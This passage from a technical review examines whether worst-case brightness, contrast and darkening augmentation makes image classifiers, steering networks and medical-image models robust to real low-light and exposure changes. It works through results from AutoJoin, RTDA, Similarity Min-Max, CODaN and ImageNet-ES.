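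The control trains on every level of every change without a search. The table shows gains in mean accuracy over ordinary training on SullyChen, a set of driving images, in percentage points averaged over the test conditions. Mean accuracy is the share of predictions within a given tolerance of the true steering angle, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 (apparently in degrees). The unseen changes are snow, frost, fog, pixelation, JPEG compression and two kinds of blur.

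| Training | Unaltered | One change | Several changes | Unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every level, no search | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Most harmful levels | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Most harmful levels, with frequency branch | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| MaxUp | −7.8 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the frequency branch is a network addition unrelated to the search. Searching added less than 1 point on single changes and about 6 points on several changes at once. Both methods trained only on single changes, so the larger gain can't come from finding harmful combinations. The final period of training on unaltered images might explain the gain on unaltered test images.

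Shen and colleagues suggest that MaxUp loses variety because its single worst copy can come from any type of change, and that picking the worst level within each type preserves variety. A joint search over brightness, contrast and gamma could similarly lose variety by selecting mostly one type of change.

On CIFAR-100-C, their method had an average error of 22.0%, compared with 38.3% for AugMix. The comparison didn't include a control trained without the search, so it doesn't show how much of the 16-point improvement came from choosing harmful levels.

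### Steering: random levels

*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same nine changes but draws their strengths at random. Training starts with unaltered images, and the maximum strength rises after each epoch in which the loss improves. For training only, the method adds a decoder, an extra network that learns to reconstruct the unaltered image from the altered one.

In one experiment, they drew levels at random only from those Shen's group had chosen. The next table gives the mean steering-angle error on four sets of driving images, with Shen's method first in each cell and random levels second.

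| Driving images | Unaltered | One change | Several changes | Unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 3.08 / 3.42 | 3.76 / 4.42 | 16.27 / 10.12 | 6.01 / 5.65 |
| A2D2 | 7.74 / 6.95 | 8.32 / 7.35 | 15.06 / 8.72 | 9.99 / 9.20 |
| Honda | 0.93 / 1.08 | 2.52 / 1.86 | 13.20 / 17.14 | 4.94 / 3.18 |
| Waymo | 18.01 / 18.57 | 19.77 / 19.14 | 20.28 / 32.87 | 18.77 / 21.52 |

Random levels gave lower errors on single changes and on unseen changes in three of the four datasets. With several changes at once, each method had lower errors on two datasets, by large margins. That test has only six combinations of settings, which may be why its results vary so much. Shen's method did better on unaltered images in three datasets, probably helped by its final training on such images.

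The decoder complicates this comparison because only the networks with random levels had one. Villarreal and colleagues also trained a network on SullyChen without the decoder, drawing strengths from the full continuous range. Its error on images with single changes was 3.81, close to the 3.76 of Shen's method, and its errors were lower than Shen's on images with several changes (11.90) and unseen changes (5.33). Random strengths therefore did at least about as well on this dataset even without the decoder.

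Random training was also much faster, taking 131 seconds per epoch on the Honda images, compared with 164 for AugMix and 785 for Shen's method. Shen's method is probably slower mainly because it trains on ten copies of the dataset per epoch, rather than because of its search. Shen and colleagues report that their method was better after 2,500 seconds than its competitors were after 25,000, but those competitors did not include training with one random level per image.

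Small differences between these steering results may be due to chance. The full AutoJoin method had an error of 3.53 on single changes in SullyChen. When Villarreal and colleagues raised the maximum strength of the edits by between 10% and 50%, the error rose to between 4.14 and 4.33, and when they lowered it by 10%, the error rose to 4.46. It would be surprising if slightly stronger and slightly weaker edits were both so much worse, so the 3.53 may come from an unusually good training run.

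The choice of training changes had a larger effect. Leaving out hue, saturation and value raised the error on tests with several changes from 11.21 to 18.05, while leaving out red, green and blue raised it to 14.71. These tests alter all of these channels, so the results show that it helps to train on changes similar to those in the test.

### Medical images: harmful noise with preset contrast changes

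Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined pixel-noise adversarial training with contrast changes. Their method, RTDA, searches only for harmful noise. Its loss is

$$\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x);\, f_\theta(g(x));\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where δ is the harmful noise and g(x) is an augmented copy of the image. As in AugMix, the second term penalizes inconsistent predictions, but here the correct label goes with the noisy image. In these experiments, the augmented copies included the contrast changes used in the tests. There is no version that searches for harmful contrast settings, so the study can't compare random and worst-case contrast training.

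The researchers trained networks to detect respiratory disease in chest X-rays and lung ultrasound, and breast cancer in mammograms. They tested the networks for all three image types on images with higher contrast, a corruption that ImageNet-C lacks. They also tested the ultrasound networks on images with lower contrast. Low contrast can occur in ultrasound when the operator presses the probe too hard against the body.

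They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If a patient has the disease, the squared difference is 0.01 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.16 for a prediction of 0.6. Both predictions would usually count as correct, so a better Brier score doesn't always mean higher accuracy.

Training against pixel noise alone left the X-ray and ultrasound networks sensitive to contrast changes, which agrees with the results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. AugMix and plain contrast augmentation, neither of which uses a search, scored best on high-contrast X-rays. On high-contrast mammograms, plain augmentation did best and RTDA came second. On ultrasound images with altered contrast, AugMix again scored better than RTDA, while plain augmentation overfitted and the researchers left it out of the results.

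RTDA's advantage was handling noise and contrast changes together. On X-rays, it was the only method with good Brier scores at both contrast levels and high accuracy under adversarial noise. On ultrasound, handling both lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who needs protection only against contrast changes would have little reason to add the noise search.

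## Tests on real low-light photographs

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing worst-case photometric training on real night photographs in *Similarity Min-Max*. They trained a classifier on daytime photographs that a second network had darkened in ways chosen to be harmful. Accuracy on night photographs rose from 53.3% to 65.9%, but about 90% of this gain remained when they no longer chose the darkening to be harmful. For AugMix and color jitter, the best evidence comes from photographs taken in a controlled dark room, where neither method helped much.

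### How a dark scene differs from a darkened image

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how a camera makes an image. Light reaches the sensor, which converts it into an electrical signal, and the camera's processor reduces noise and adjusts colors before saving the result. Brightness and gamma edits act on the finished image, so they can't reproduce the effects of too little light reaching the sensor.

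Real low-light photographs differ from digitally darkened ones mainly in noise. A pixel that should collect N photons typically collects about √N too many or too few. Suppose one pixel should collect 500 photons in daylight and its neighbor, which images a slightly lighter surface, should collect 600. The table compares darkening the finished photograph tenfold with taking it in a tenth of the light, ignoring rounding and the camera's own processing.

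| Image | First pixel | Neighbor | Typical error in first pixel | Chance that the neighbor isn't brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight photograph | 500 | 600 | 22 (4.5%) | 0.1% |
| The same, darkened tenfold by software | 50 | 60 | 2.2 (4.5%) | 0.1% |
| Photograph in a tenth of the light | 50 | 60 | 7.1 (14%) | 18% |

Software darkening shrinks the noise along with the signal, so the edge between the two surfaces remains. In the real dark exposure, the edge disappears or reverses almost one time in five. Brightening that image multiplies signal and noise equally, so it doesn't restore the edge. The camera's electronics also add noise that does not shrink as the light fades.

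Lamps also change colors. Under a lamp that emits little blue light, a white shirt might have red, green and blue values of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.10. The usual color jitter edits can't produce this tint from a gray pixel, because changing brightness, contrast, saturation or hue leaves gray pixels gray. If the camera corrects the tint by tripling the blue channel, it also triples the noise in that channel.

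Artificial lights can reverse which parts of a scene are brighter. The sky is usually brighter than the road by day, but at night a streetlamp can make the road brighter than the sky. Applying a single gamma value to an image never changes which of two gray pixels is brighter, so it cannot turn the daytime scene into the nighttime one. Cameras also often compensate for darkness with a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects.

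Most low-light datasets consist of real photographs because simulated darkness often misses these effects, according to *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025). *NightOwls*, a paper on a dataset of pedestrians at night, reports that detectors did clearly worse at night than by day even when their training included night images.

### Training against harmful darkening

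Luo and colleagues tested their method on CODaN, a set of photographs in ten categories. The dataset's page, *Common Objects Day and Night*, lists 10,000 daytime training photographs, 500 validation photographs, and separate test sets of 2,500 day and 2,500 night photographs. Luo and colleagues used no night photographs in training.

Their method has two parts: a darkening network D and the feature extractor F of the classifier, which turns an image I into a list of numbers. D tries to make the features of the darkened image differ from those of the original, and F tries to make them agree:

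$$\max_{\theta_F} \min_{\theta_D} \; \mathrm{Sim}\big(F(I), F(D(I))\big) + \mathcal{R}_D(\theta_D) - \mathcal{R}_F(\theta_F)$$

Sim measures similarity. When training D, it is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Without the regularizers R_D and R_F, D could meet its training objective by turning every photograph black, and F could meet its own by giving every image the same features.

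D darkens each pixel value x by applying the following curve eight times:

$$h(x, \alpha) = \alpha x^2 + (1-\alpha)x$$

A pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.31 when α is 0.1, and 0.007 when α is 0.5. The network sets a separate α for each pixel and color channel, so two pixels with the same original value can end up different. The curve leaves a value of 1 unchanged, so D has a second adjustment that can darken white areas.

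Four penalties make up R_D:

- An exposure penalty measures how far each pixel's brightness lies from a target, which is a random value between 0 and 0.5 for the whole image. If the target is 0.3, a black image has a penalty of 0.3 at every pixel.
- A color penalty limits color shifts.
- A smoothness penalty discourages small differences in α between neighboring pixels. It grows until the difference reaches 0.02, then shrinks and vanishes at 0.04, so abrupt changes at the edges of objects cost nothing.
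- The last penalty keeps the second adjustment small, so that the main curve does most of the darkening.

Luo and colleagues first train D for 15 epochs against a frozen classifier trained only on daytime images. They then freeze D and train the classifier for 90 epochs on original and darkened photographs, both correctly labeled. The exposure target in this second step is between 0 and 0.2, with some random variation across the image. An additional loss encourages the two versions of each photograph to have similar features. It compares the classifier's output with that of a slowly updated copy of the classifier, which helps prevent the features from becoming identical for all images. Training the two networks in alternation instead lowered night accuracy from 65.9% to 63.8%.

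Unlike worst-case photometric training, this method darkens parts of the image by different amounts, is designed to change the features rather than raise the classification loss, and doesn't adapt as the classifier improves.

### How much the adversarial part adds

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the method and also replaced D with simple brightness or gamma darkening. All networks in the table are ResNet-18s without ImageNet pretraining. "Feature agreement" is the extra loss in the second step.

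| Darkening | Chosen to change features | Feature agreement | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 53.3% |
| Brightness | No | Yes | 58.0% |
| Gamma | No | Yes | 64.0% |
| Darkening network | No | No | 64.1% |
| Darkening network | No | Yes | 64.6% |
| Darkening network | Yes | No | 64.9% |
| Darkening network | Yes | Yes | 65.9% |

Gamma darkening alone provides 10.6 of the 12.6 points. Choosing the darkening for its effect on the features adds 1.3 points with the agreement loss and 0.8 without it. Part of the gain over the baseline could come from the 90 additional epochs of training, which the baseline may not have had. This doesn't affect the comparisons among the darkening methods.

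A difference of 1.3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that on 15% of the 2,500 test images, exactly one of the two networks is right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{2500}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

Accuracy also varies between training runs. *CIConv* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021), the code page for a competing method, lists night accuracies on the same test that vary by about 1 point for the two main networks. If both of Luo's figures are averages of three such runs, this variation adds 0.8 points of uncertainty, and the combined standard error is about 1.1 points.

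Luo and colleagues tried several settings for the brightness and gamma controls and reported the best result. If they chose by accuracy on the night test set, 64.0% is slightly too favorable to gamma. They also chose D's curve partly because it gave better results than the alternatives, so tuning may have helped both gamma and D.

The main text of *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) describes the setting for these controls as fixed, but the supplement describes random draws from a fixed range, so it is not entirely clear whether the settings were random. The supplement gives a gamma of 3, which darkens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.125. It also gives a brightness factor of 2, which would brighten the image if applied as written, so the intended change was probably halving. Halving would darken the same pixel only to 0.25, and this weaker darkening might explain part of the 6-point difference between brightness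 and gamma.

Another experiment suggests that which darkening is harmful depends on the network. Luo and colleagues trained D against a VGG16 or an AlexNet, then used it to train the ResNet-18. Night accuracy was 63.5% with the VGG16 and 62.3% with the AlexNet, both below the 64.6% reached when D was trained without any adversarial loss. Darkening chosen to mislead an old model may therefore not be good training material for a new one.

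### Color-invariant layers, enhancement and camera simulation

A developer can also build resistance to lighting changes into the network. Color-invariant convolution, the method on Lengyel and colleagues' code page, adds an input layer of edge detectors derived from the physics of light reflecting off surfaces. Its most successful version, W, essentially divides differences between neighboring pixels by the local intensity. For pixels of 0.5 and 0.6, the difference divided by the mean is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. In a tenth of the light, it is 0.01/0.055, the same value.

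With this layer, W, Lengyel and colleagues raised night accuracy on CODaN from 48.3% to 59.7%, and day accuracy from 80.4% to 81.5%. The other four color-invariant layers they list slightly lowered day accuracy and reached only 50% to 53% at night. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, W scored 60.3%, 7 points above their baseline but below simple gamma darkening. The layer divides by the intensity, which cancels a gain but not noise. When two pixels collect 50 and 60 photons, the random error in the difference is about as large as the difference itself.

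Enhancement methods instead brighten the test photograph and leave the classifier unchanged. Six enhancement methods in Luo and colleagues' comparison scored between 56.7% and 58.7%. *IA-CLAHE* (2026) used a newer method, which equalizes the histogram while limiting the increase in contrast by an amount adapted to each image. Its accuracy was 60.3% on the CODaN night images and 80.4% on the day images.

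Ordinary histogram equalization scored 77.5% by day but only 51.6% at night in the same study. Equalization largely cancels global changes in gain and gamma, so the two scores would be close if the day and night photographs differed only in that way. The 26-point difference suggests that noise, artificial lights and differences between the scenes have a large effect on accuracy.

Simulating the camera could in principle reproduce the noise. MAET estimates the sensor's signal from a finished photograph and uses it to generate a synthetic night image. In Luo and colleagues' version, it scored only 56.5%, which they attribute to sensor-specific settings that don't suit other cameras. Gamma darkening, which doesn't model a sensor, scored 7.5 points higher, so more physical detail does not guarantee better training images.

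*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) tested enhancement networks on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs with objects from 12 categories. The researchers enhanced the photographs with each network, then fine-tuned an object detector on the enhanced versions. A network trained on darkness simulated in the sensor's raw data led to better detection than one trained on darkness and noise added to finished images, by at least 0.11 in mean average precision, a standard detection score. But the two networks also had different designs, so the simulation may not explain all of the difference.

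Researchers have also tried to separate the lighting in an image from the reflectance of its surfaces. *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation* trains a detector to use the reflectance, again without real night images. It reports strong results on ExDark, CODaN and a dataset of faces in the dark.

### Street scenes at night

Luo and colleagues repeated their experiments with semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They trained on 2,975 daytime street scenes and tested on two sets of night scenes. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) in percent. This is the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

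| Method | Nighttime Driving | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Best of six enhancement methods | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Camera simulation (MAET) | 28.1 | 26.4 |
| Color-invariant layer | 41.2 | 34.5 |
| Gamma darkening | 40.4 | 35.1 |
| Brightness darkening | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| Darkening network, not adversarial | 42.4 | 39.5 |
| Darkening network, adversarial | 44.9 | 40.2 |

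The adversarial loss adds 2.5 points on Nighttime Driving and 0.7 on Dark Zurich. Together with the 1.3-point gain on CODaN, these results make it more likely that the loss has a small but real benefit. However, Nighttime Driving has only 50 test images and Dark Zurich only 151, and the same researchers designed and tuned the method in all three experiments.

Darkening images with brightness works better here than darkening them with gamma, the reverse of the result on CODaN, so no single darkening formula is best for every task. Enhancing the images gives worse results than leaving them unchanged, perhaps because brightening a street scene also brightens the glare around headlights and lamps.

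The adversarial method scored 28.5% on NightCity, a third set of night scenes, compared with 25.1% for the color-invariant layer and 23.0% for ordinary training. Luo and colleagues also raised accuracy at recognizing actions in dark videos from 47.0% to 51.5%. Neither result shows whether the gain came from harmful darkening specifically or from darkening in general.

### Color jitter and AugMix under real exposures

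The CODaN results don't isolate the effect of ordinary color jitter, because Lengyel and colleagues' code page lists no network trained without it. Their baseline scored 48.3% at night, 32 points lower than by day. Their example training command uses jitter with a strength of 0.3. If they trained the baseline this way, the gap remained despite the jitter.

Jitter of this strength darkens images much less than the gamma setting does. A brightness factor of 0.7, the lowest in the 0.7 to 1.3 range, reduces a pixel value of 0.5 to 0.35, while a gamma of 3 reduces it to 0.125. Luo and colleagues also used color jitter in their second training step, so their darkening methods did not replace it. No published experiment appears to test AugMix on CODaN, or jitter with a range wide enough to match their gamma setting.

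Baek and colleagues tested jitter and AugMix together on a different kind of real image. In a dark room with two ceiling lamps, they displayed ImageNet photographs on a screen and photographed the screen with the lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Its main test set shows 1,000 photographs at 27 combinations of three camera settings:

- Sensitivity (ISO) is 250, 2,000 or 16,000. A higher value brightens the image but can add noise.
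- Exposure time is 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1000 of a second.
- Aperture, the size of the lens opening, is f/5, f/9 or f/16, where a higher number lets in less light.

Before clipping, the brightest combination gives an image about 160,000 times (250 × 64 × 10) as bright as the darkest, so many images are almost black or almost white. ImageNet-ES therefore tests both underexposure and overexposure, not only low light.

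The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways. In three, they replaced half of the training photographs with real exposures from the same studio. The table gives accuracy in percent on matching subsets of the three benchmarks, which cover 200 categories.

| Training edits | Real exposures in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring | No | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
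| Also color jitter, solarizing and posterizing | No | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | No | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring | Yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Also color jitter, solarizing and posterizing | Yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | Yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Color jitter, solarizing and posterizing together raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 0.8 points without real exposures and lowered it by 1.3 points with them. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 6 points in both cases but lowered it slightly on ImageNet-ES. The small changes on ImageNet-ES may be due to chance, because the many test images show only 1,000 different photographs, but a gain as large as the one on ImageNet-C would probably still have been visible.

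Fine-tuning on real exposures added between 4.1 and 6.2 points, far more than any of the digital edits. The comparison favors real exposures, since the training and test images came from the same camera, screen and room. Fine-tuning also used only about 1,000 original photographs, and AugMix or jitter might help more in full training on 1.2 million.

### Large pretrained models

ImageNet-ES contains photographs of a screen, which emits its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect. With automatic exposure, turning off the lamps lowered accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore photographed printed images under six lighting settings to create a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes it as the more realistic test of ambient light.

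The next table gives accuracy in percent. The first three columns show the original photographs, the screen with automatic exposure, and the prints with automatic exposure. For the last column, the researchers photographed each print at all 27 manual settings and kept the image on which the network was most confident.

| Network | Original | Screen | Prints | Prints, chosen exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
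| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50, larger training set, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 30.8 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP, largest version tested | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2, largest version tested | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 | 82.9 |

The second ResNet-50 is about 20 points better than the first on both automatic-exposure tests. It was trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, and was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of images. The larger training set may account for most of the difference, because AugMix and DeepAugment did not help in the fine-tuning experiment, where the amount of training data stayed the same.

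DINOv2 is by far the most accurate on photographed prints but still loses 32 points compared with the original photographs. In Zimmerli and colleagues' test, its largest version lost at most 3.3 points when software changed the brightness at random. The two tests have different categories, and photographing a print can also add blur, glare and color shifts. Still, a small loss under digital brightness edits does not guarantee good results with a real camera.

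Choosing a better exposure gave DINOv2 another 20 points and the plain ResNet-50 another 26. With a good exposure, the plain ResNet-50 scored 43.3%, compared with 36.2% for the AugMix-trained version at automatic exposure. This only works when the developer controls the camera, so it can't help with existing photographs.

Updating a network's normalization statistics on the test images is a remedy that needs less computation, but it worked inconsistently. For a ResNet-18 with automatic exposure, three such methods raised accuracy on prints from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%, but lowered accuracy on the screen images from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%.

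Some recent vision-language models still perform worse in the dark. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many models reached an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none did at night. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1. Night-vision enhancement recovered part of the loss for several models. Two small models in Google's Gemma family had the best overall results, so the benchmark probably did not include the strongest models of 2026.

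### Whether ImageNet-C scores predict low-light accuracy

No published study appears to have measured the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-C's brightness or contrast images and accuracy on low-light photographs. A close relationship is doubtful for brightness, because that corruption only brightens images.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested many models on synthetic changes to images and on natural ones, such as new photographs of the same categories and successive video frames. To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers compared effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's score on ordinary images would predict. Effective robustness on some synthetic tests predicted effective robustness on some natural ones, but no synthetic test correlated highly with all the natural ones. None of the natural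 test sets focused specifically on low light.

A synthetic test seems to work best when it imitates the real problem. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that accuracy on synthetic blur predicts accuracy on real blur well, while other experiments found no correlation between standard synthetic corruptions and natural ones. It also shows that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. By this logic, a synthetic test of low-light accuracy would need to combine darkening, noise and color shifts.

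ImageNet-C can still distinguish between very different models. DINOv2's largest version does much better than a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, on the screen images and on the prints. But when Baek and colleagues changed only how the training images were edited for a ResNet-50, the version with the higher ImageNet-C score did slightly worse on real exposures. Their ImageNet-C scores pool all the corruptions, so the contrast score alone might have better predicted accuracy on real exposures.
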